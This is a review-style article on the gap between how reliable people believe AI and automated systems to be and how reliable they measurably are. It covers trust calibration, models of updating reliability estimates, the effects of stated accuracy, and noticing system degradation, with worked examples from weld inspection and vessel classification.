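# Perceived and measured reliability of AI systems, and how transparency changes the gap between them

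## What measured reliability, perceived reliability, trust and reliance mean

People who work with an AI system form an opinion of how often it is right, and they can greatly overestimate or underestimate this. Overestimating it leads them to follow bad advice, and underestimating it leads them to reject good advice. Research on this gap began in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, when the machines were mostly autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. The same questions now come up with diagnostic software and chatbots.

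Researchers distinguish four terms that people often mix up in ordinary speech. Measured reliability is how often a system performs correctly on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. Perceived reliability is a person's own estimate of how often the system is, or will be, correct. Some authors call these objective and subjective reliability. Trust is a person's attitude toward the system, and reliance is what the person does with it.

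In an imaginary pipe factory, a camera photographs all the welds, and a program marks each weld as sound or faulty. An inspector sees the photograph and the mark, and can accept or reject the mark.

### Measured reliability depends on the mix of tasks

Suppose 90% of the welds are ordinary straight joints, and the program is right on 99% of them. The other 10% are unusual: repairs, odd angles, rare alloys. On those it is right 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 welds, the program marks 891 of the 900 ordinary ones correctly and 60 of the 100 unusual ones, 951 in all. Its measured reliability is the average of the two rates, weighted by each type's share of the work:

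0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.951, or 95.1%

Now suppose the factory sends all the unusual welds to its most senior inspector. The program is right about 60% of the welds this inspector sees, and the inspector is correct to say so. For a colleague who checks straight joints, the program is right 99% of the time. Only someone who handles the full mix sees the overall accuracy of 95.1%, because 40 of the program's 49 errors are on the unusual welds, which make up a tenth of the work.

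The weights can also change while the program stays the same. If the factory takes on more repairs and the unusual share rises to 30%, measured reliability falls to 87.3%. To tell a change in the program from a change in the work or in the inspectors' standards, the factory could keep an old version of the program as a frozen reference for comparing later judgments with earlier ones.

A system's reliability depends on the conditions it is used in as well as the task. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, give the example of air traffic control, where changing weather affects how reliably software resolves conflicts between aircraft. A reliability figure therefore means little without its test set and conditions. Even then, the test set can leave out cases that fail in use, and companies' own tests have missed real faults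 that users noticed.

### What a single percentage leaves out

Two programs can both score 95.1% and be very different to work with because one is more consistent. One might always fail on welds with a certain kind of glare, while the other sometimes gives the same photograph different marks on different runs. An inspector can learn to double-check welds with that glare but has no way to learn when the second program will err. Consistency matters for trust under a theory by Jacovi and colleagues, described in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026), which holds that a user's ability to anticipate how a model will perform builds trust more than the model's accuracy does.

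Severity is missing too. Passing a cracked weld on a gas line counts as one error, and so does flagging a harmless scratch.

An accuracy score also doesn't distinguish false alarms, which report something that is not there, from misses, which fail to report something that is. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 welds are faulty. A cautious program finds all 20 but also flags 49 sound welds. A laxer one flags 34 sound welds and misses 15 faulty ones. Each makes 49 errors and scores 95.1%. A program that marked every weld sound would score higher, at 98%, without finding any of the faults.

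The cautious program has another awkward property. It raises 69 alarms, and only 20 of them are real:

P(fault given an alarm) = 20 / (20 + 49) ≈ 29%

The program catches every fault and passes 95% of the sound welds, yet most of its alarms are false because faults are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, similarly argued that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds, because collisions are rare. An inspector who has to check every flagged weld will say that the program is usually wrong. A manager who quotes 95.1% will disagree, but both are right, because the inspector is judging only the alarms and the manager's figure covers all the program's marks.

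### Perceived reliability and trust

Perceived reliability is a person's belief about how likely a system is to be right. If the inspector thinks the program gets 80 welds in 100 right, her perceived reliability is 80%, whatever the factory's tests found. Strickland and colleagues treat this belief as one component of trust.

Much of the field uses the definition of trust that John Lee and Katrina See gave in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. The inspector would not need to trust the program if she could see at a glance whether each mark was right, and trust would hardly matter if a wrong mark harmed nobody. She could still estimate the program's reliability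 in either case.

Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain that they take from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. The inspector believes the program catches most cracks, so she feels she can depend on it, intends to accept its marks, and then does so if she can. The beliefs rest on information about the automation's performance (what it does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Perceived reliability belongs mostly to performance, so an inspector can put the program's reliability at 95% and still distrust it because she suspects that management tuned it to pass more pipe. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguish performance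 trust from moral trust, and point out that a system can be reliable and unethical.

A widely used model of trust between people, by Mayer and colleagues, instead defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is an intention rather than an attitude. Stites and colleagues note that results from studies using the two definitions are hard to compare. Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust an AI system at all, because trust requires someone who can have good will or honor a commitment. On their view, people can only rely on AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that whether people in fact treat AI as something to trust is a separate question, and that the evidence suggests they do. That seems enough to justify studying the attitude, even if "trust" is the wrong word for it.

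### Reliance, misuse and disuse

Reliance is behavior, such as accepting a mark or leaving the program to handle the whole line unattended. Research on alarms often distinguishes compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means leaving the system alone while it is silent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, uses "reliance" for any case in which people take up that advice.

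Reliance depends on more than trust. A tired inspector with 300 welds to clear may accept marks that she doubts. Her confidence in her own judgment matters too. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes a proposal by Lee and Moray that operators rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Suppose the inspector alone is right on 97% of ordinary welds and 85% of unusual ones. Her best policy is to accept the program's marks on ordinary welds, where it is right 99% of the time, and use her own judgment on the unusual ones. This gets 97.6% of welds right, compared with 95.1% for the program alone and 95.8% for her alone. To do this, she needs separate estimates of the program's reliability on ordinary and unusual welds.

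The standard terms for failures in how people use automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They say it is commonly caused by false alarms, which multiply when designers set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the event is. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effects on the people who still work in it. Lee and See give real examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

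For AI that gives advice one case at a time, researchers usually define the two errors case by case:

| | The mark is right | The mark is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector accepts | Appropriate | Misuse (over-reliance) |
| Inspector rejects | Disuse (under-reliance) | Appropriate |

Raees and Papangelis use this scheme to show why the rate of agreement with a system is a poor measure of how well someone relies on it. An inspector who accepts everything agrees with the program 100% of the time and lets all 49 errors through. Matching her acceptance rate to the program's reliability would be no better. If she accepted 951 marks and reversed 49 at random, she would on average reverse about 47 correct marks and catch two or three wrong ones. About 90.7% of the final marks would be right, compared with 95.1% if she accepted everything. She needs to be able to tell right marks from wrong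 ones and act on the difference, which is what Raees and Papangelis mean by appropriate reliance.

The case-by-case scheme also has a weakness, because it counts every accepted error as over-reliance, even when the person who accepted it judged well. On ordinary welds, the inspector does better by accepting every mark than by using her own judgment, but this still produces nine cases of "misuse" in every 900. She could not have avoided those errors with the information she had.

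### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is the match between perceived and measured reliability, or between trust and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

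Perceived reliability is easy to compare with measured reliability because both are percentages. If the system is right 95.1% of the time on the full mix, an inspector who handles that mix and estimates 80% is 15.1 points too low. Trust is harder to compare because nobody knows what percentage corresponds to five on a seven-point scale. Both comparisons require knowing what the system can do. For this reason, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 papers, excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation. Without knowing how much trust the system deserved, one can't tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a causal condition from older literature, that trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes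 it. An inspector who estimates 95% for every machine will sometimes be right by luck, since her estimate doesn't depend on how reliable the machine is.

Calibration is different from sensitivity, the ability to tell more reliable systems from less reliable ones. Suppose three programs have measured reliabilities of 95%, 80% and 60%. One inspector estimates 75%, 60% and 40%, which ranks them correctly but underestimates each by 20 points. Another estimates 78% for all three, which is almost exactly their average but doesn't distinguish between them. A factory choosing one program should ask the first inspector, because her ranking is correct even though her estimates are too low. Underestimates like hers are common because of how people learn from experience.

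The same distinction applies to single answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) defines it for the confidence scores that an AI system attaches to its predictions, but it also applies to a person's judgments. Suppose the inspector rates how likely the program's mark is to be right for each weld. Her ratings are well calibrated if the marks she rates at 80% turn out right 80% of the time, and they are sensitive if she rates right marks higher than wrong ones. Sensitivity is commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right mark has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Li and Steyvers note that a model's poor calibration can often be repaired afterward by rescaling its scores, while improving its sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or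 its training. Something similar should hold for people. The pessimistic inspector could correct her ratings by adding 20 points, but no such correction would help the colleague who sees no difference.

Lee and See use a related concept, resolution, which takes into account the size of the differences between estimates as well as their order. Someone who estimates 70%, 69% and 68% for the three programs ranks them correctly but has poor resolution, because the programs differ in capability much more than the estimates suggest. Lee and See also distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust. Trust with high functional specificity varies between the parts or modes of a system, as when the inspector keeps one estimate for straight joints and another for repairs. Trust with high temporal specificity responds to moment-to-moment changes, such as the camera lens getting dirty.

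### How researchers measure perceived reliability

The most direct way to measure perceived reliability is to ask for a number. In the task that Strickland and colleagues analyzed, participants saw after each decision whether the automation had been right, and were then asked, "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" They answered on a slider from 0 to 100 that started at 50. The answer is on the same scale as measured reliability, and asking after every trial shows how the estimate changes. But repeated questions interrupt the work, and the wording affects the answer. Because this question is about the next classification, a person who expects the next weld to be difficult can reasonably give a lower figure than the program's record so far.

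Questionnaires are more common. Kohn and colleagues counted thirty measures of trust in automation, sixteen of them self-reports, and found that researchers most often used their own scales, frequently with a single question. The most used published questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, which asks about reliability, integrity and deception, among other things. Researchers have found that it leans toward positive answers. Everett and colleagues object that many scales combine answers to questions such as whether a system is reliable with answers about whether the person trusts it. The combined score cannot show whether perceived reliability changed. Some scales, such as the nine-item Trust in Automated Systems Test, separate how well people think they understand a system from how well they think it performs.

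The third approach infers the estimate from behavior, such as how often people accept advice, change their answer after a disagreement, check the system's work or take over from it. Researchers can record every decision without interrupting the task. But the same decision can come from different states of mind, as Stites and colleagues point out. An inspector might accept a program's mark because she thinks the program is very reliable or because her shift is about to end.

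Questionnaires and behavior can disagree as measures of trust, partly because a questionnaire at the end of a session depends on memory, while behavior accumulates throughout. High risk can also make people do the work themselves even when they think well of the system, and a heavy workload can make them rely on it even when they don't. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites earlier work in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match their use of it. Social concerns also affect reliance. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as less trustworthy than their teaching staff but relied on it more, because it was always available and they could ask it questions anonymously.

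The right measure depends on the question. A percentage estimate is the closest measure of what someone believes about a system's reliability, but finding out whether that belief does any harm requires observing what the person does.

### Kinds of transparency

Transparency is information for users about a system. Researchers use the word for several things, and each could affect the inspector's estimate differently:

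- What the system does and what it is for, including the cases its designers never meant it to handle.
- How it reaches its outputs, either in general or for one answer, such as a highlight on the part of the photograph that led to a "faulty" mark.
- How well it performs: an overall score, separate scores for straight joints and repairs, or a confidence figure for each weld.
- Why it failed, after an error. This overlaps with trust repair, which is anything done after an error to restore trust, whether an explanation, an apology or a fix.

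## How people estimate reliability from expectation and experience

An inspector who has just started using the weld program can judge it only by what she has heard about it and what she expects of software in general. After a few hundred welds, she can also judge it by its record, provided she finds out which marks were wrong. Most of what researchers know about how people combine expectation and experience comes from laboratory tasks, where experimenters can set a system's reliability, change it without warning and ask participants for a new estimate after every answer.

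### Estimates after every answer

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* and a companion paper, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students classify vessels on a sea chart. For each vessel, students used a set of rules to choose one of six types, such as cargo vessel, and rated their confidence in the choice. An automated aid then recommended a type, which they could accept or reject. After seeing the correct answer, they used a slider to answer the question quoted earlier, about the aid's next classification.

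Across three experiments, 260 students took part. The researchers excluded 20 who did not seem to be engaging with the estimates, for instance because they left the slider at its default of 50% more than half the time. Each student was in one of eight conditions:

| Experiment | Vessels | How often the aid was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 vessels, then 75% |
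| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, starting with either |
| 3 | 160 | 90%, apart from a drop to 70%, 50% or 30% for vessels 41 to 80 |

Nobody warned the students that the aid's reliability would change. On average, their estimates moved toward its true reliability but lagged behind and never quite reached it. After a period of low reliability, students gave lower estimates even once the aid had become highly reliable again.

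The aid's latest answer also had a large influence: students gave lower reliability estimates just after an error than just after a correct answer, which psychologists call a recency effect. In these experiments, an error if anything made further errors in the same block less likely, because the researchers had fixed the number of correct answers in each block of eight or ten vessels. An aid due to make one error in a block of ten, for example, would get all the rest right after that error. Lowering the estimate makes sense when one error makes others more likely, as it might when a sensor breaks.

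Students accepted more advice when they rated the aid above their own ability, much as Lee and Moray had proposed. But Hutchinson and colleagues also found that a period of low reliability made students' estimates and their acceptance of advice diverge.

### Models of how the estimate changes

Strickland and colleagues used these data to compare eight models of how a person gets from one estimate to the next. They fitted each model to each student separately, because the average of people who learn in different ways may not describe any of them.

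In the Bayesian model, reliability is a fixed quantity that the user gradually pins down. The user starts with a belief equivalent to having already seen p correct answers and q errors, and adds each new answer to the count:

estimate = (p + correct answers) / (p + q + all answers)

The model gives every answer the same weight, however old, so it cannot account for recency effects. Under the model, someone who has seen an aid give 40 answers at 95% reliability and then 40 at 55% will estimate its reliability at close to 75%, even though it is now right only 55% of the time.

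The delta rule comes from research on learning in general. The user compares each outcome with the current estimate and moves the estimate part of the way toward it:

r(t) = r(t−1) + α × (outcome − r(t−1))

Here r(t) is the estimate after answer t, the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. With an estimate of 0.80 and a learning rate of 0.10, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.82 and an error lowers it to 0.72. The error moves the estimate four times as far because it was further from what the user expected.

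Applying the rule many times gives a weighted average of past answers. The latest answer has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. An answer loses half its weight after about 23 more answers at a learning rate of 0.03, and after fewer than two at 0.35.

A single learning rate was a poor compromise, because the students reacted strongly to the latest answer, which requires a high rate, but also kept some memory of how the aid had done over dozens of vessels, which requires a low one. In the two-speed version, which Strickland and colleagues call a two-kernel delta rule, the user keeps one estimate that updates slowly and another that updates quickly, and normally reports the slow one. When the two differ by more than a threshold, a sign that something may have changed, the user reports the fast one until the gap closes.

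The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. The two-speed rule scored best in seven of the eight conditions, even though it has four learning parameters and the simple delta rule has two. In the eighth, the best score went to a model in which people recall a single past answer, with recent answers more likely to come to mind. Without one student who gave unusual answers, the two-speed rule scored best there too.

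The design of the slider may have favored gradual changes. Gallistel and colleagues earlier argued that people leave an estimate alone until the evidence against it is strong enough, and then change it in one jump. In their experiment, the slider stayed where the participant had last put it, so leaving it there took the least effort. Hutchinson's slider went back to 50% every time, so a small change took no more effort than no change. Strickland and colleagues also think that expert operators, who have seen far more than 160 answers, may well learn in jumps, because they have less reason to revise an estimate unless something notable happens.

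### A worked example of the two-speed rule

For the students whose aid began at 90%, the fitted parameters averaged 0.78 for the starting estimate, 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. Suppose the aid gets nine vessels right, then two wrong, then one right:

| Latest answers | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
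| Nine correct | 0.833 | 0.995 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| One error | 0.808 | 0.647 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| A second error | 0.784 | 0.421 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| One correct | 0.790 | 0.623 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

The first error has little effect. The second takes the gap past the threshold, and the reported estimate falls to 0.42, although the aid has been right 9 times out of 11. One correct answer then brings it back to 0.79. A Bayesian who also started at 0.78, with a prior worth ten earlier answers, would have gone from 0.88 before the errors to 0.84 after the first, 0.80 after the second, and 0.81 after the correct answer.

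The order of the answers also matters. If the aid gets one vessel right between its two errors, the gap reaches only 0.29 and the reported estimate never falls below 0.79. A user who sees the two errors back to back will briefly think much worse of the same system, even though it has been right 10 times in 12 in both cases.

These averages illustrate the mechanism but do not predict an individual student's answer. There may be no student who had all four values. The answers were also noisy, with a fitted standard deviation of 14 percentage points in this group, so a student whose underlying estimate was 83% could easily answer 70% or 95%.

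The same arithmetic explains the lag. In the condition that alternated between 95% and 55%, starting at 95%, the average starting estimate was 0.74 and the slow rate was again 0.03. Leaving aside the switches to the fast estimate, the slow estimate rises to about 0.89 after 40 answers at 95%, falls to 0.65 after the next 40 at 55%, and rises to 0.86 after 40 more at 95%. It doesn't reach either true value, and it is lower at the end of the second period at 95% than at the end of the first.

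### People learn in different ways

For 83% of the students, one model fit clearly better than the next best. Among those in the condition that began at 90%, the two-speed rule fit best for 42%, the simple delta rule for 15%, and the Bayesian model for only 3%. Another 21% were best described as not learning at all and giving answers scattered around a fixed figure. That share was 47% in the condition where the aid's reliability dropped only from 90% to 70% and then recovered. Some of these students may not have been trying, but a person could also reasonably decide that a small, temporary dip was not worth tracking.

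The average change in a group's estimates can be the same whether everyone revises a little or some people revise a lot and others not at all. Earlier work had mostly compared the average person's revision with that of an ideal Bayesian. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) instead separates learning from not updating at all. In its experiment, participants saw an AI recommendation, decided whether to rely on it, found out whether it was correct and then reported how likely they thought the AI was to be correct in future.

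How a person learns from experience with a system may be predictable. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted people into types by how their trust changed over time and predicted each person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. How useful this prediction is depends on how common each type is, since always guessing the most common type can also be accurate.

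The vessel task was simple in two ways that probably matter outside the laboratory. Students had nothing else to do, whereas an operator with several jobs might stop keeping track of the aid when busy and rely on an old estimate. The aid's errors were also unrelated to the kind of vessel, so students had no reason to keep a separate estimate for each kind, whereas the weld inspector keeps a separate one for repairs.

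### Why estimates tend to be too low

People often underestimate good but imperfect systems, according to earlier work reviewed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they give each error too much weight.

Slow learning would have a similar effect even without such an expectation. Someone who starts with an estimate of 78% for a system that is right 95% of the time, and who learns at a rate of 0.03, will still be about five points too low after 40 answers. Starting too high would produce the opposite error, but the starting estimate for this system can be at most five points too high.

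The two-speed rule also pulls the reported figure down. If the slow estimate is over 0.69 and the threshold is 0.31, the fast estimate can trigger a switch only by falling below the slow one, which it can easily do, because no estimate can go above 1. Every switch therefore lowers the reported figure. With the averages from the worked example, the effect is only a couple of points over a long run, because switches are rare, but it would persist however long the person used the system.

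Part of the underestimation could also come from how researchers measure it. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that a slider that always starts at 50% may anchor people's answers, which would pull estimates down for an aid that is right 75% or 90% of the time. They repeated their analysis allowing for systematic distortions in how people report probabilities, and the two-speed rule still performed better than the alternatives. That supports the account of learning, but it doesn't show how much of the underestimation was real.

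More experience with a system might correct people's estimates of its reliability, although this could depend on which errors they notice. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examined how estimates change with exposure to a decision aid and with how noticeable its errors are. It evaluated sensitivity and calibration separately.

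### What people hear beforehand

In the third vessel experiment, the researchers told students at the start that the aid had been right 90% of the time. The students' fitted starting estimates averaged between 0.77 and 0.84 across the three conditions, compared with 0.58 to 0.78 in the first two experiments, where students had no such information. Being told the figure seems to have raised the starting estimates, though not to 0.90. However, this compares different experiments, and the starting estimates come from the model.

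Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants in a simulated warehouse used automation that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some participants that it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. The first two groups underestimated its reliability, even though one of them had heard the true figure. Surprisingly, the group told 90% gave the most accurate estimates, presumably because the inflated figure roughly offset the usual tendency to underestimate. This is weak support for inflating the figure, because Zhang and colleagues also describe a simulated X-ray task in which people with high expectations reacted more strongly when reliability changed.

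The largest study of stated accuracy is Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). In its first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some knew nothing about the model's accuracy, while the others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set. Every stated figure was true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies and picked 40 cases on which all four made the same predictions.

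Participants got no feedback on individual cases, but halfway through, after 20 cases, a screen showed how often they and the model had been right. The model's score was always 80%. Before seeing that screen, people who had been told the model was more accurate switched to its prediction more often and reported more trust in it. The stated accuracy still had an effect afterward, but a smaller one. Offering ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

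A second experiment varied how accurate the model was in the cases people observed. The stated figure still had an effect when the model had been right on all 20 cases, but a very small effect at most when it had been right on only 55%. This is roughly how a sensible person would respond. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, so 80% on a short test is weak evidence against a claim of 90%. The chance that it gets 11 (55%) or fewer is below one in ten thousand, so anyone who sees that should conclude that the claim is false or doesn't apply to the cases at hand.

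In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues also looked at how individuals' trust changed after the feedback screen. People seemed to compare the model with themselves and trust it more if it had done better than they had, except when it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. This suggests that falling far short of a stated accuracy can reduce trust even when the model is still the better predictor. The study measured only trust and agreement, so it doesn't show how accurate, as a percentage, people thought the model was.

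*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) did ask participants to estimate an AI's accuracy as a percentage, after an experiment in which some of them had received information about it. The average estimate was nearly the same with the information (68.2%) as without it (67.0%), but the typical estimate was off by 13.8 points with the information and 18.4 without it. The averages were similar because overestimates and underestimates canceled out. Despite the difference in accuracy, both groups moved toward the AI's recommendations in much the same way overall.

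People often respond differently to a chance of success and the equivalent chance of failure, but the choice between these wordings had no significant effect on trust or perceived reliability in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a driving-simulator study of 30 people. Before each drive, a screen described the automated system in words. A system that was right 75% of the time was described as having either "a relatively high chance" of success or a relatively low chance of failure. Trust was slightly higher after the failure wording, the reverse of what one would expect.

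This is limited evidence that framing is harmless. The descriptions used no percentages, and 30 people may be too few to reveal a small effect. Actual reliability had a clear effect, with trust averaging 4.05 on a five-point scale when the system was always right, 3.40 at 75% and 3.09 at 50%. However, the wording changed along with the reliability, so people with the worst system also kept reading that it was likely to fail. Li and colleagues also told them before each drive that they were getting a different system from a different supplier, which gave them little reason to build up an estimate from earlier drives. The description may therefore account for part of the difference between the groups.

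### When trust does not follow reliability

In the vessel studies, people's estimates slowly followed reliability. Some studies of self-reported trust have found no change at all. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people decide whether images made of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or mostly orange, which was hard to see because the split was 51 to 49. After answering, participants saw an automated recommendation and could change their answer. For half of the 80 people in the analysis, the reliability of the recommendations rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, with 50 images at each step. For the other half, it fell from 100% to 50%.

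Every ten images, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system." Their ratings stayed flat in both groups, but when the aid disagreed with them, people tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The difference between the two trends was significant, although neither trend was significant on its own.

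These participants never learned which answers were right, which could explain why their trust didn't follow reliability. With a split of 51 to 49, a person who disagrees with the aid can hardly tell who made the mistake. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore repeated the rising and falling schedules with 80 people who saw the correct answer after every image. Trust still didn't follow reliability. The group that started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the group that started with one no better than a coin toss, even at the end, when the first group's aid had fallen to chance and the second group's had become perfect.

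The two-speed rule alone cannot explain this, because even a slow learning rate of 0.03 would move an estimate more than three quarters of the way to a new value over fifty answers. The question may explain part of the discrepancy. "I can trust the automated system" measures an attitude, which people may form early and keep, while a question about the next classification directs attention to the record. The changes also came in small steps, unlike the sudden drop from 90% to 30% in the third vessel experiment.

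Early impressions do seem to become harder to change. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* summarizes three regularities that Yang and colleagues identified in how trust changes over time: it stays close to its level just before, it falls more easily than it rises, and it settles as people get used to a system. A delta rule with a constant rate never settles, because each new answer moves the estimate by the same fraction of the surprise. In the Bayesian model, each new answer counts for less than the one before. That model best described very few students in the vessel experiments, but people may come to resemble it in this one respect over longer use.

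It isn't clear how much harm a flat trust rating does. In Holland and Neyedli's study, people's final accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggests they kept using its advice at every level of reliability. This link was stronger in the group that began with the perfect aid, so their good first impression probably made them rely on it for longer than they should have. But Zhang and colleagues cite research by Merritt and colleagues that found no evidence that people who adjusted their perceptions to an aid's changing reliability performed better or caught more of its failures.

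### Noticing that a system has got worse

A system can become less reliable with no sign except its errors, for example when a camera lens clouds over or a factory changes its steel supplier. Anyone would then find it hard to tell a real decline from a run of bad luck. If errors occur at random, a system that is right 90% of the time makes an average of 10 errors in 100 answers, with a standard deviation of 3. A drop to 85% adds 5 errors on average, or about 1.7 standard deviations. A system that is right 75% of the time averages 25 errors, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so the 5 errors added by a drop to 70% amount to only about 1.2 standard deviations. In the first 20 answers after either drop, the user sees an average of one extra error.

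*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an automated aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. Sixty people checked the work of an aid that looked for scratches on smartphone screens. In each of 12 scenarios, they had at least 60 training trials to learn how reliable the aid was. They then completed up to 100 more trials and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its reliability had fallen permanently. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90% and either stayed there or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

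From the button presses, the researchers estimated the drop at which half of the scenarios would have produced a report:

| Trials so far | Drop needed, starting at 75% | Drop needed, starting at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 trials are extrapolations, since no aid lost more than 10 points. By 100 trials, people seem to have been better at noticing a decline in the worse aid, contrary to statistical expectation, because they also reported many declines that had not happened. The fitted model implies that a typical participant would press the button within 100 trials in about 31% of scenarios where a 75% aid stayed the same, compared with 9% for a 90% aid. A low threshold therefore partly reflects readiness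 to press. As the drop got larger, reports rose more steeply for the 90% aid, as expected statistically.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a good start makes people more cautious about declaring a failure because they attribute the first few errors to chance. This may be true, but the better aid also produced fewer chance clusters of errors that people could mistake for a decline. Individuals also varied a great deal. According to the same model, someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to press the button would report a nonexistent decline in the 75% aid about three times in four, while someone one standard deviation less inclined would do so about one time in sixteen. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, similarly found that people did not notice changes in a robot's reliability in the way probability theory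 would predict. Outside the laboratory, users' standards can also rise over months, so an unchanged system may seem to be getting worse.

Tan's participants knew that a decline was possible and that they should watch for it. People who are busy with the work itself notice much less. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Participants read in the instructions that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue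 that something was badly wrong.

After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed the decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% to 58%, still far above the AI's own score of zero in the last block. They were therefore overriding many wrong recommendations without concluding that the system had failed.

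Half of the participants had to make their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The researchers had expected this to help participants catch errors, but it did not. Participants' unaided performance showed no significant decline over the four blocks, but their confidence in those diagnoses fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues think the 96% figure may have led participants to attribute disagreements to their own mistakes. The trial sequence did not show participants the correct diagnosis, so when they disagreed with the AI, they could rely only on its stated accuracy and their opinion of themselves.

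## Why some errors lower trust more than others

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did, as the delta rule predicts for a system that is usually right. But the rule treats all errors alike, while how much an error lowers trust depends on how hard the task was, whether the system raised a false alarm or missed something, how much harm the error could cause and when it happened.

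### Errors on easy tasks

If the weld program passes a joint with a crack that any apprentice could see, the inspector may conclude that it can't judge a difficult repair. This is usually a good inference about a person, because someone who fails at easy tasks tends to fail at hard ones too. It can be a bad inference about software, because the tasks that are hard for software may differ from those that are hard for people.

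Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether people make this inference about machines. Participants looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds. In both experiments, people who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. In the first experiment, this meant they rejected its advice on trials where it missed no targets. In both, they also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

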